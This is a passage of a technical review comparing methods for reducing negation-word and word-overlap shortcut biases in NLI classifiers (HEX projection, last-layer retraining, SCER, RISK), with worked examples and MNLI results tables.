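- The part of F_A that F_G explains is 2 · (1, 1, 0, 0) = (2, 2, 0, 0).
- The residual F_L is (3, 1, 0, 2) − (2, 2, 0, 0) = (1, −1, 0, 2).

The two "never" pairs now have an average score of zero, and they would still have it if both original scores had been ten points higher. Raising the contradiction score whenever "never" appears therefore doesn't lower the model's loss, but distinguishing the two pairs still can. The dot product of F_L and F_G is zero. Subtracting F_G itself from the original scores would instead give (2, 0, 0, 2), which still has a dot product of 2 with F_G.

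A dot product of zero does not guarantee a correlation of zero, because the regression has no constant term. In the example, the pairs without "never" have an average contradiction score of 1 after the projection, so "never" now goes with a lower score.

A pair's result also depends on the other pairs in the batch. If the batch contained only the first and third pairs, the coefficient would be 3 and the first pair's score would be 0 instead of 1. Wang and colleagues recommend batches with more examples than labels. With three pairs and three labels, the columns of F_G could usually fit any scores exactly, so every score would become 0.

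Training minimises the loss on F_L plus 0.3 times the loss on F_G. The second term keeps the sub-model predicting the label. Wang and colleagues warn that F_G could otherwise end up containing useless information, making HEX no different from ordinary training. They also saw large fluctuations during training, so Zhou and Bansal followed their advice to stabilise it by starting from a trained classifier, keeping its bottom layer fixed and normalising the inputs to the projection in every batch.

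### What happens at test time

At test time, the classifier predicts with F_P, so it needs neither the sub-model nor the projection, and its prediction for one pair doesn't depend on any other pair. Wang and colleagues also tried predicting with F_L, which made no significant difference on synthetic images but lowered accuracy from 34.3% to 21.6% in one of the office settings.

Using F_P makes the constraint indirect, because no part of the loss measures F_P itself. If f is linear, F_A is the sum of F_P and F_G, up to a constant. The projection then removes F_G along with any part of F_P that F_G can explain, so that part has no effect on the loss on F_L. The loss therefore doesn't reward the main model for learning the shortcut, but it also doesn't penalize the model for keeping a shortcut it has already learned. Gradient reversal, by contrast, trains the model to remove that information.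 Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether F_P relies less on the shortcuts.

### Results on the two biases

Zhou and Bansal trained each classifier five times, with and without the constraint. They repeated the experiment with a BiLSTM of two layers instead of the usual three. The table shows percent accuracy, on matched MNLI in the first row and on the hard half in the others.

| Test set | Three layers, ordinary | Three layers, constrained | Two layers, ordinary | Two layers, constrained |
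|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI data | 69.8 | 68.4 | 69.8 | 68.5 |
| Contradiction words, balanced | 45.7 | 56.3 | 44.8 | 54.1 |
| Contradiction words, Stress* | 38.7 | 48.0 | 40.0 | 49.9 |
| Word overlap, balanced | 59.4 | 69.3 | 58.6 | 68.1 |
| Word overlap, stress test | 37.6 | 46.6 | 40.5 | 49.6 |

Hard-half accuracy rose by 9 to 11 points on every test, while MNLI accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three layers and 1.3 with two. On the balanced sets, these gains are larger than any Zhou and Bansal got from added data or debiased embeddings. They are also much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of at most 2.3 points. Results on the overlap stress test are noisier. The nine-point gain with three layers is about the same size as the ordinary classifier's standard deviation of 9.6 points, but chance is a less likely explanation because the gain was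 similar with two layers, where the standard deviation was 5.5 points.

A higher score on the hard half could simply mean that the model predicts the tempting label less often, as happened with the debiased embeddings. For the three-layer model, accuracy on the other half, calculated from the overall figures, gives different answers for the two biases:

| Balanced set | Hard half | Other half | Overall |
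|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction words | 45.7 → 56.3 | 95.3 → 88.9 | 70.5 → 72.6 |
| Word overlap | 59.4 → 69.3 | 93.2 → 80.9 | 76.3 → 75.1 |

On pairs with contradiction words, the model gained more accuracy on the hard half than it lost on the contradictions, so it got better at judging these pairs. On pairs with many shared words, it lost more accuracy on entailments than it gained on non-entailments. It predicted entailment less often for these pairs but was no more accurate overall.

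The overlap stress test rules out the simplest explanation, that the constrained model just avoids the entailment label. The test adds a phrase that makes the overlap lower than usual, so entailments are the hard examples. A model that avoided the label would have done worse on them, but accuracy on entailments rose by nine points, and accuracy on the remaining pairs fell by only about a point. The constrained model predicts entailment less often when overlap is high and more often when it is artificially low, as expected if it relied less on overlap.

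Both shortcuts remain to some extent. The difference in accuracy between the two halves of the balanced set fell from 50 to 33 points for contradiction words and from 34 to 12 points for overlap.

Zhou and Bansal also tried to increase the gain by combining the constraint with added training data, but this did not help further. They also tried using two bag-of-words sub-models, each trained from a different starting point and with its own projection. This improved results on the overlap stress test but gave equal or worse results on the others.

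### An example of changed word importance

Zhou and Bansal used LIME to see what the classifier had learned. LIME estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction by removing words and observing how the prediction changes. They chose a pair from the balanced contradiction-word set that the ordinary classifier got wrong and the constrained one got right. The ordinary classifier predicted contradiction almost entirely because the hypothesis contained "no". In the constrained classifier, other words mattered more, including "bad", which occurs in both sentences, and the time-related words "passed" and "longer", but "no" still pushed the prediction strongly towards contradiction.

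In a second example, from Stress*, the words "and" and "not" in the added phrase misled the ordinary classifier, while the constrained one gave more weight to words such as "have" and "before".

Both examples illustrate reduced reliance on a single word, but neither is evidence that the classifier relies more on word order. LIME measures the importance of individual words, and a bag-of-words model could also detect that "bad" occurs in both sentences. Zhou and Bansal picked the examples to illustrate the method, so the examples don't show how common such changes are.

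### Later tests of HEX on images

Two later papers tested the original version of HEX on images, with much worse results. *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) used handwritten digits whose background colour almost always matched the digit during training. On test images with random background colours, average accuracy was 51.2% with ordinary training and 18.0% with HEX. HEX also lowered accuracy on images that followed the training pattern, from 100% to 74.1%. The paper attributes the failure to HEX's module measuring texture when the shortcut was colour.

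*Learning from Failure* (2020) varied the strength of the shortcut in two datasets. The shortcut was again the colour of a digit in one, and in the other it was a type of image corruption that usually appeared with a certain kind of object. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on test images where the shortcut carries no information.

| Training images that follow the shortcut | Coloured digits, ordinary | Coloured digits, HEX | Corrupted objects, ordinary | Corrupted objects, HEX |
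|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6 | 70.4 | 45.2 | 21.7 |
| 98% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 30.2 | 17.8 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 52.0 | 22.7 | 16.6 |
| 99.5% | 35.3 | 41.4 | 17.9 | 15.4 |

HEX helped with coloured digits only when the shortcut was extremely strong, and it always hurt performance on corrupted objects. A second version of the corrupted dataset gave similar results.

These failures show that a poorly chosen weak model can make HEX considerably worse than no debiasing at all. They don't carry over directly to NLI, because a bag-of-words sub-model can represent both contradiction words and overlap, so it fits the shortcuts much better than a texture module fits colour.

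### Words are also real evidence

Another problem is that the bag-of-words sub-model can learn from genuine evidence as well as shortcuts. For example, it can learn from the word "asleep" in a hypothesis that follows a premise about a man running. The projection then removes this evidence from the training signal along with the shortcuts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for images. Their texture module picks up some of an image's real content, so HEX slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary handwritten digits.

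*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* uses two probabilities to make this objection more precise. A feature's probability of necessity for a label is the chance that an example with both would lose the label if the feature changed. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if the feature were added. Word overlap has a high probability of necessity for entailment. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis makes the pair neutral. Overlap isn't sufficient, though, because many high-overlap pairs are not entailments.

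The same paper reports a test of removing such a feature completely. The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on data in which overlap did not predict the label, then applied INLP to its vectors. After about 300 rounds, a linear classifier had become much worse at detecting overlap, but accuracy had also dropped sharply on non-entailments with high overlap, the examples that debiasing should help. Removing an irrelevant cue, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, had little effect on accuracy.

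HEX is less drastic, because it erases nothing from u_main. The BiLSTM's vector can still indicate which words the sentences share, and the classifier can still combine this with word order. This may be why the loss on MNLI was so small, whereas ESIM, which also uses BiLSTMs, lost more than nine points under product of experts with a bag-of-words sub-model. The loss might also be small because HEX removes less of what the words predict, which would fit the shortcuts that remain on the balanced sets. The two experiments used different classifiers, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

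### Dependence that a linear projection misses

A linear regression also removes only linear relationships. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that two variables can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. Suppose the bag-of-words sub-model gives three pairs the scores (−1, 0, 1), and the main model gives them (1, −2, 1). The dot product is zero, so the projection changes nothing. But for each pair, the main model's score is three times the square of the sub-model's score, minus two, so it adds no information to the sub-model's score.

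*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* proposes a stricter constraint called ReBias. It adds a penalty to the loss based on the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence that, with a suitable choice of kernel, is zero only when two variables are independent. The weak model trains to predict the label while staying as dependent on the main model as possible, and the main model trains to predict the label while becoming independent of the weak model. If both models are linear and the inputs follow a normal distribution, this constraint is equivalent to an orthogonality condition, so the difference matters only in more complex cases, such as neural networks.

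On the coloured digits, ReBias reached an average accuracy of 62.7%, compared with 51.2% for ordinary training. Part of its advantage over HEX comes from a better-matched weak model, which processes single pixels and so can learn colour but not shape. The paper suggests using bag-of-words classifiers as the weak models for entailment, but its experiments cover only images and video.

### Similar constraints on BERT

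Zhou and Bansal left BERT-type models for future work because, in their view, these models have no single rich vector to constrain. No later paper appears to have applied HEX itself to such a model. The obstacle may be smaller than they thought, because a BERT classifier usually passes a single vector to its last layer, computed for a special marker at the start of the input. Two later methods apply a related constraint to this vector.

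Wu and Gui (2022), in *Less is Better*, train BERT to compress the vector into a space with fewer dimensions. They assume that shortcut features are redundant because examples without the bias don't share them. Their method, RISK, includes a matrix A that projects each vector z into the smaller space, and adds this loss:

λ Σ ‖z − AᵀAz‖ + λ ‖AAᵀ − I‖²

The first term is small when the projection preserves most of each vector, and the second keeps A close to an orthogonal projection. Because the distances in the first term are not squared, unusual examples influence the result less than in ordinary principal component analysis. Another term trains a decoder to reconstruct the original vector from the compressed one.

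| Test | BERT | RISK without the projection loss | RISK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched MNLI | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| HANS | 61.2 | 64.6 | 71.3 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 55.1 | 57.7 | 63.9 |
| PAWS | 36.1 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

Averaged over five runs, RISK gained ten percentage points of accuracy on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI, and about two thirds of that gain disappeared without the projection loss. This is good evidence that constraining the pair representation can help BERT. It is weaker evidence for Zhou and Bansal's approach, because RISK has no bag-of-words sub-model and its loss doesn't identify which features are lexical. A shortcut that varies across most of the training examples, as overlap does, could remain in the compressed representation.

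The other method targets a named cue. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) look for two directions in the vector together, one that predicts the cue and one that predicts the label, and require them to be perpendicular. They repeat the search until they find no more directions that predict the cue better than the label, then remove the cue's directions and train a new linear classifier on what is left. Estimating both together is meant to avoid the problem Kumar and colleagues described, in which a classifier trained to detect the cue also uses genuine evidence for the label.

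Holstege and colleagues tested the method on a two-label version of MNLI, with two exclamation marks as the cue. They first applied it to a BERT model that had never learned the cue, as Kumar and colleagues recommend for any removal method. Of the methods tested, only this one did not lower accuracy. But with a BERT model that had learned the cue, it did no better than LEACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning mixes the cue with the evidence for the label in BERT's vector, so that perpendicular directions can no longer separate them. Negation and overlap would probably be harder to separate than exclamation marks, because they do affect the label.

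## The case for retraining or realigning only the last layer

Holstege and colleagues remove the cue from BERT's vector before fitting a new last layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that a new last layer can be enough by itself. They think a network learns the features it needs through ordinary training, even when it mostly relies on a shortcut, and that the problem is that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. If they are right, there is no need to erase anything from the representation or change how the encoder learns.

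### Useful features with the wrong weights

The main evidence from Kirichenko and colleagues comes from images. In the Waterbirds dataset, a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training images show the bird against the matching background. A network trained on these images reached only 73.8% accuracy in its worst group. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. The first network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background often had more influence on its predictions. For a network that had never seen a mismatched background, switching to grey raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%.

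They also found that the network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the last layer adds up separate contributions like this, new weights can reduce one without changing the other.

The claim did not always hold in another experiment, where each image combined an easy cue, a handwritten 0 or 1, with a harder picture that determined the label. The network learned the harder feature poorly when the digit always agreed with the label and the harder picture was a photograph of a car or truck. Lexical cues in MNLI are much less reliable, so MNLI should be a more favourable case.

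### Deep feature reweighting

The method that follows from this view is deep feature reweighting (DFR). On MNLI, with negation words as the shortcut, it has five steps:

1. Train BERT on the whole training set in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the last layer. Run held-out pairs through the encoder and save the pair representations.
3. Draw a balanced set from the held-out pairs. The smallest of the six groups, entailments with a negation word, has 613 pairs there, so take all of them and a random 613 from each other group, which makes 3,678.
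4. Rescale each coordinate to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then fit a logistic regression that predicts the label. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights sets many of them to zero, which helps because the balanced set is small relative to the number of coordinates.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random balanced sets and average the weights.

In the balanced set, exactly a third of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, the same share as among pairs without one. A negation word therefore doesn't help predict the label, and giving it weight doesn't improve the regression's fit. Only the strength of the penalty needs tuning.

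The table compares the percent accuracy on MNLI of DFR and other methods that use group labels. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), from Sagawa and colleagues, trains the whole model to minimise the loss of the worst group. Spread Spurious Attribute uses the held-out group labels to infer group labels for the training set, then trains the whole model with the inferred labels.

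| Method | Group labels used to train the model | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 65.9 | 82.8 |
| Ordinary training on a balanced subset | Training data | 68.9 | not reported |
| DFR | Held-out data | 74.7 | 82.1 |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | Held-out data | 76.6 | 79.9 |
| Group DRO | Training data | 77.7 | 81.4 |

DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 8.8 points and lowered average accuracy by only 0.7. It also did much better than training the whole model on balanced data. The smallest training group has 1,521 pairs, so a balanced subset contains only about 9,100 of the 206,000 training pairs. With DFR, the encoder can learn from all 206,000 pairs, and only the last layer needs balanced data.

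The MNLI result gives weaker support for calling last-layer retraining "sufficient". DFR had higher worst-group accuracy than Group DRO on Waterbirds (92.9% against 91.4%), but was three points behind on MNLI. Spread Spurious Attribute also had higher worst-group accuracy than DFR with the same held-out labels, though it lowered average accuracy more.

### Better training or a better pretrained model

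A gap between DFR and Group DRO could mean that robust training produces better features, or that it puts better weights on similar features. Izmailov and colleagues tested these explanations by refitting the last layer of models trained in different ways. If Group DRO produced better features, its models should still outperform the others after the refit.

They did this on MNLI and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxicity, and the shortcut is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Early stopping means keeping the version of the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

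| Training method | MNLI, before refit | MNLI, after | CivilComments, before refit | CivilComments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.5 | 72.6 | 61.0 | 78.8 |
| Sampling all groups equally often | 62.0 | 71.6 | 73.5 | 79.3 |
| Group DRO | 70.1 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 80.2 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 73.5 | 73.3 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

Refitting the last layer narrows the spread of the MNLI results from 11.5 points to 1.7. It does not improve Group DRO with early stopping, which had apparently already found good last-layer weights. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Group DRO succeeds mostly by weighting features better and only slightly by learning better ones.

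The pretrained model made a much larger difference. The MNLI experiment was repeated with two sizes each of BERT and DeBERTa, a stronger model of the same general type. The last column gives the results when only the last layer is ever trained on NLI data.

| Model | Average | Worst group | Worst group after refit | Worst group after refit, encoder not trained on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, no pretraining | 59.1 | 26.0 | 45.4 | not reported |
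| BERT-Base | 82.3 | 66.1 | 73.8 | 37.4 |
| BERT-Large | 84.6 | 70.6 | 76.6 | 34.4 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.9 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 58.5 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 90.2 | 81.2 | 84.8 | 61.8 |

Switching from BERT-Base to DeBERTa-Large raised worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer by 11 points, and pretraining BERT-Base raised it by 28. DeBERTa-Base without a refit did better than every BERT model with a refit. But pretraining alone was not enough, because BERT-Base scored close to chance until its encoder had also trained on MNLI. The features DFR relies on therefore come largely from ordinary training on the biased data.

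These results support the claim about the last layer, but a new last layer depends on the quality of the encoder's features. A randomly initialised encoder provides few useful ones. Zhou and Bansal's BiLSTM started with pretrained word vectors but no pretrained sentence encoder, so the results for BERT may not apply to it.

### The role of balanced data

Refitting could help because the data is balanced or because a second round of training on unseen examples is useful in itself. Earlier work favoured the second explanation because it found gains even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that balance accounts for most of the benefit. They varied the small groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones in both sets, and refitting brought substantial gains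 only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. On standard MNLI without group balancing, ordinary training that also used the held-out pairs did better than any version of refitting.

DFR is therefore partly a way of correcting the data, but it uses the corrected data to retrain only the last layer. Equal groups may not be the best choice, since worst-group accuracy on MNLI fell as the held-out groups approached equal size. DFR also assumes that ordinary training learns the genuine features alongside the shortcut, and Hill and colleagues point out that nobody has a full theoretical explanation of why this happens.

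A variant called automatic feature reweighting refits the layer without group labels. In a dataset with equally common labels, such as MNLI, it gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(−γp̂), where p̂ is the original model's probability for the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with a probability of 0.2 counts 20 times as much as one with 0.95. This resembles the reweighting methods that use a bias-only model, except that it uses the original model instead. Hill and colleagues attribute its gains to better balance as well, because low-probability examples come disproportionately from the small groups. They expect refitting methods that don't use group labels to perform at best about as well as DFR.

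### Penalising a spurious direction

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, object that reweighting examples affects the representation only indirectly, so a shortcut can persist in it. Their method, SCER, trains the whole model with Group DRO and adds two terms that act on the pair representation and the last layer together.

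It starts from the average pair representation μ(y, d) of each group, where y is the label and d records whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. Two vectors summarise how these averages differ:

Δ_spur = average over labels of |μ(y, negation) − μ(y, no negation)|

Δ_core = average over d of |μ(y, d) − μ(y′, d)| for different labels y and y′

The spurious direction Δ_spur compares pairs that share a label but differ in negation. The core direction Δ_core compares pairs that have different labels but are alike in negation. If βⱼ is the last layer's weight vector for label j, m the number of labels and Σ the covariance matrix of the representations, the alignment between the layer and a direction Δ is

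cor(β, Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ βⱼ·Δ / (‖βⱼ‖_Σ ‖Δ‖_Σ), where ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv)

SCER multiplies each alignment by the size of the direction and adds the results to the Group DRO loss:

L_spur = cor(β, Δ_spur) · ‖Δ_spur‖_Σ

L_core = cor(β, Δ_core) · ‖Δ_core‖_Σ

L_total = L_GroupDRO + λ_spur · L_spur − λ_core · L_core

The size ‖Δ‖_Σ cancels, leaving the average of βⱼ·Δ/‖βⱼ‖_Σ. The numerator is the change in a label's score when the representation moves by Δ, and the denominator is that score's standard deviation. L_spur therefore measures how far a negation word alone moves the scores, relative to how much they normally vary.

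Park and colleagues derive these terms from a formula for the error in the worst group. In a simplified model with two labels, that error is normally

Φ(½ L_spur − ½ L_core)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. In plain words, errors in the worst group become more common as the shortcut pulls harder on the score, and less common as the genuine evidence does.

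Suppose the first coordinate of the representation carries the genuine evidence and the second carries the negation cue. Let Δ_core = (2, 0), Δ_spur = (0, 2) and Σ = I, the identity matrix.

- With last-layer weights of (3, 4), L_spur is 8/5 = 1.6 and L_core is 6/5 = 1.2. The worst-group error is Φ(0.2), or 58%.
- Turning the weights to (4, 3) swaps the two values, and the error falls to Φ(−0.2), or 42%.
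- Keeping the weights at (3, 4) but halving Δ_spur to (0, 1) reduces L_spur to 0.8. The error is again 42%.
- Weights of (1, 0), which ignore the cue, give an error of 16%. A successful DFR refit would approach this solution without changing the representation.

The derivation assumes that every group is normally distributed with the same covariance, and that the training data contain almost no examples that contradict the shortcut. MNLI has thousands of such examples, and it has three labels instead of two.

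With three labels, the published formula for the alignment can also miss a bias, because it averages over labels without removing the signs. If a negation word raises the score for contradiction and lowers the other two, the alignments might be 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. Their average is zero, so there is no penalty even though the layer relies heavily on negation. The absolute values cause another problem, because the proof uses plain differences. Taking absolute values turns a difference of (1, −1) into (1, 1), which is perpendicular to it.

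### SCER's results on MNLI

The practical case for SCER therefore depends on its measured results. These are the accuracies that Park and colleagues report for BERT on MNLI, in percent:

| Method | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.8 | 80.9 |
| DFR | 68.5 | 81.7 |
| Group DRO | 76.0 | 81.1 |
| SCER | 76.8 | 80.4 |

SCER's ten-point lead over ordinary training comes mostly from Group DRO, which is part of its loss. The two new terms add only 0.8 points over Group DRO alone. The standard deviations over three runs are 0.5 for SCER and 0.7 for Group DRO, so this difference could easily be chance.

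In a second comparison, which follows the set-up of Izmailov and colleagues, SCER reached 77.9% and Group DRO with early stopping reached 73.5%. This lead is larger than in the first comparison, but Park and colleagues give no standard deviations for it, and Group DRO reached 77.7% in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison.

The evidence for the added terms is stronger on coloured digits, where colour is the shortcut. When colour agreed with the label in 95% of the training images, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% with neither term, 71.6% with either one alone and 72.8% with both. At 99% agreement, SCER reached 56.0% and Group DRO 38.7%. This suggests that the terms matter most when counterexamples are very rare. Park and colleagues did not test the terms separately on text.

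The low score for DFR is harder to interpret. Park and colleagues took the 68.5% from an earlier benchmark, and it is 6.2 points below the original result. SCER's advantage over DFR is 8.3 points using the benchmark figure, but only 2.1 points using the original result.

### What each method needs

| | DFR | SCER |
|---|---|---|
| Group labels | Held-out pairs only | All training pairs, and validation pairs for choosing settings |
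| Balanced held-out data | Yes | No |
| When the researcher names the shortcut | Before refitting the last layer | Before training the model |
| Parts that change | Last layer | Encoder and last layer |

For negation, group labels take almost no work, because a program can search the hypotheses for a list of words. The held-out data that DFR needs is harder to supply, because entailments with a negation word are so rare that a validation set of 82,462 labelled pairs contained only 613. With DFR, however, a researcher who discovers a new shortcut after training can refit the last layer in minutes, while SCER would require training the model again.

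Both methods need someone to identify the shortcut, whereas HEX needs only a weak model that can learn it. Park and colleagues say SCER can be used without group labels if another algorithm infers the groups. On coloured digits, this combination reached an average accuracy of 72.6%, and 65.1% when the inferred groups were only about 70% accurate. They did not test it on MNLI.

They also criticise DFR for failing completely when ordinary training has not captured the genuine features, for instance because a group is missing from the training data. But a missing group does not always cause DFR to fail. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on digits whose colour always matched the label, and refitting the last layer raised its worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%. DFR still needs examples of the missing group in the held-out data.

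All the MNLI results above concern negation, so they leave open whether either method also reduces word-overlap bias.

### Between the embedding and the classifier

Zhou and Bansal treated debiasing at the embedding level and debiasing at the classifier level as alternatives. SCER doesn't fit this division because its penalty depends on the product of the pair representation's spurious direction and the last layer's weights. The "embedding" in SCER's name refers to this pair representation, whereas Zhou and Bansal tried to debias word vectors. Training can lower the penalty by turning the weights away from the spurious direction, or by changing the encoder so that pairs with and without negation words have more similar representations. In the numerical example, either change reduced the error from 58% to 42%. Each training step updates both the encoder and the last layer, so we can't tell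 from a lower penalty which of the two has improved.

DFR keeps the encoder from ordinary training unchanged, so any gain must come from the new last layer and the balanced data used to fit it. For BERT and negation words, DFR therefore gives more direct evidence than SCER that changing the prediction layer alone can reduce lexical bias.

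## What the 2020 comparison shows and leaves undecided

Deep feature reweighting isolates the last layer, but its tests on MNLI cover only negation. Zhou and Bansal measured both lexical biases for all three interventions and concluded that the prediction layer is the most promising place to intervene. Their results are good evidence that their prediction-layer method made the classifier rely less on both cues, but don't show that the classifier became better at telling the labels apart. The results also don't separate the effect of where the method intervenes from the effect of the technique itself.

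### The three interventions side by side

Each table cell gives percent accuracy before and after the intervention. For the two data methods, the table reports results for the number of added examples that gave the highest hard-half accuracy on that test set, which slightly overstates their accuracy. The embedding rows show the single-word variant, with its own baseline.

| Bias | Intervention | Ordinary MNLI data | Balanced set, all | Balanced set, hard half |
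|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction words | Repeated examples (20,000) | 69.8 → 69.2 | 70.5 → 71.1 | 45.7 → 49.0 |
| | Appended phrases (50,000) | 69.8 → 69.7 | 70.5 → 71.2 | 45.7 → 47.1 |
| | Word embeddings | 70.0 → 67.8 | 70.6 → 70.3 | 45.3 → 49.5 |
| | Prediction layer | 69.8 → 68.4 | 70.5 → 72.6 | 45.7 → 56.3 |
| Word overlap | Repeated examples (50,000) | 69.8 → 69.4 | 76.3 → 76.4 | 59.4 → 64.7 |
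| | Appended phrases (500) | 69.8 → 70.0 | 76.3 → 77.2 | 59.4 → 61.3 |
| | Word embeddings | 70.0 → 67.8 | 75.4 → 73.9 | 58.5 → 56.2 |
| | Prediction layer | 69.8 → 68.4 | 76.3 → 75.1 | 59.4 → 69.3 |

On the hard half, the prediction-layer method did clearly better than the others. It gained 10.6 points on contradiction words and 9.9 on overlap, while the next best gains were 4.2 and 5.3. It also used a single classifier for both biases, whereas the data methods needed a separate one for each. Zhou and Bansal don't report whether repeating examples against one bias helped or hurt on the other.

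The ranking changes if the methods are compared by accuracy on the whole overlap set. The prediction-layer method lowered that accuracy by 1.2 points. Repeating 20,000 examples, instead of the 50,000 in the table, raised it by 1.2 points and still raised accuracy on the hard half to 64.1%.

### Treating labels evenly and telling them apart

The two halves of each balanced set are equal in size, so accuracy on the easy half, where the shortcut gives the right answer, follows from the published figures:

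easy-half accuracy = 2 · Acc − Acc_hr

A smaller gap between the halves means that the classifier treats the labels more evenly, but not necessarily that it has become better at distinguishing them. Suppose four hypotheses contain "never". Two are contradictions, with contradiction scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two are not, with scores of 0.7 and 0.3.

- If the classifier predicts contradiction for scores above 0.2, it gets both contradictions right and both of the others wrong, for an accuracy of 50%.
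- If it predicts contradiction for scores above 0.5, it also gets one of the others right, for an accuracy of 75%.

Accuracy rose and the gap shrank, but the scores didn't change. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random contradiction scores higher than a random non-contradiction, and here it is 75% for either threshold. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) cautions that a high AUC doesn't guarantee good decisions, because a good threshold may be harder to find for some models than for others. But AUC is still the right kind of measure for telling a shifted threshold from better discrimination.

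Zhou and Bansal report no AUC, but a related quantity can be estimated from the two halves. If the scores in both halves follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between their means, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(easy-half accuracy) + z(hard-half accuracy)

where z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For the ordinary classifier on contradiction words, d′ is 1.675 − 0.108 = 1.57.

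| Bias | Intervention | Easy half | Gap between halves | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction words | Repeated examples | 95.3 → 93.2 | 49.6 → 44.2 | 1.57 → 1.47 |
| | Appended phrases | 95.3 → 95.3 | 49.6 → 48.2 | 1.57 → 1.60 |
| | Word embeddings | 95.9 → 91.1 | 50.6 → 41.6 | 1.62 → 1.33 |
| | Prediction layer | 95.3 → 88.9 | 49.6 → 32.6 | 1.57 → 1.38 |
| Word overlap | Repeated examples | 93.2 → 88.1 | 33.8 → 23.4 | 1.73 → 1.56 |
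| | Appended phrases | 93.2 → 93.1 | 33.8 → 31.8 | 1.73 → 1.77 |
| | Word embeddings | 92.3 → 91.6 | 33.8 → 35.4 | 1.64 → 1.53 |
| | Prediction layer | 93.2 → 80.9 | 33.8 → 11.6 | 1.73 → 1.38 |

The prediction-layer method made the classifier treat the labels much more evenly for both biases. Repeated examples did so less, and debiased embeddings did so only for contradiction words. On overlap, the embedding method lowered accuracy on both halves. No method improved discrimination by more than 0.04, and most made it worse.

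This changes how to read the best overall result, the rise from 70.5% to 72.6% on contradiction words. The ordinary classifier predicts contradiction far too often on these pairs, so almost any reduction in those predictions raises accuracy. The constrained classifier gets 56.3% of the hard half and 88.9% of the easy half right. Under the same normal-distribution model, raising the ordinary classifier's threshold for predicting contradiction until it matched that 56.3% would leave it at 92.0% on the easy half. For overlap, the same calculation gives the ordinary classifier 89.0% on the easy half, compared with 80.9% for the constrained classifier.

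These estimates are rough. The constrained classifier could come out ahead if scores spread more widely on the hard half than on the easy half, but the spread would have to be at least 1.7 times as wide for contradiction words and 2.3 times as wide for overlap. Zhou and Bansal also don't specify whether a neutral pair labelled "entailment" counts as an error on the balanced sets. If it does, some hard-half errors are unrelated to the cue.

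A shifted threshold is still a form of debiasing. Every pair in the contradiction-word set contains a cue word, so a classifier that gives these words less weight lowers all its contradiction scores on that set by a similar amount, just as a higher threshold would. But one fixed threshold can't explain the whole result, since the constrained classifier accepted more entailments, not fewer, on the overlap stress test. The figures don't support the hope that the constraint would lead the classifier to learn more about word order.

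Changing only the decision threshold would have been a useful control. In *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, Menon, Rawat and Kumar set a separate threshold for each value of the misleading attribute in classifiers of faces and birds. This was competitive with methods that alter training. The equivalent in NLI would be to require a higher score before predicting contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains a word such as "never".

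Product of experts involves a similar trade-off in BERT. In *Looking at the Overlooked* (Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar, 2022), it raised accuracy on the hard half of HANS from 29.3% to 62.2% but lowered it on the easy half from 98.5% to 71.6%. Overall accuracy rose by only three points.

They also found the opposite bias, toward non-entailment when overlap is low, which the balanced overlap set can't detect because it contains only pairs with high overlap. On SNLI pairs in which the premise contains some, but less than a fifth, of the hypothesis's words, BERT was right on 96.7% of non-entailments but only 55.5% of entailments. None of the three debiasing methods they tried helped with such pairs. Zhou and Bansal's only evidence on low overlap comes from the stress test, which lowers overlap by adding the same phrase to every hypothesis.

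### Which differences exceed the noise

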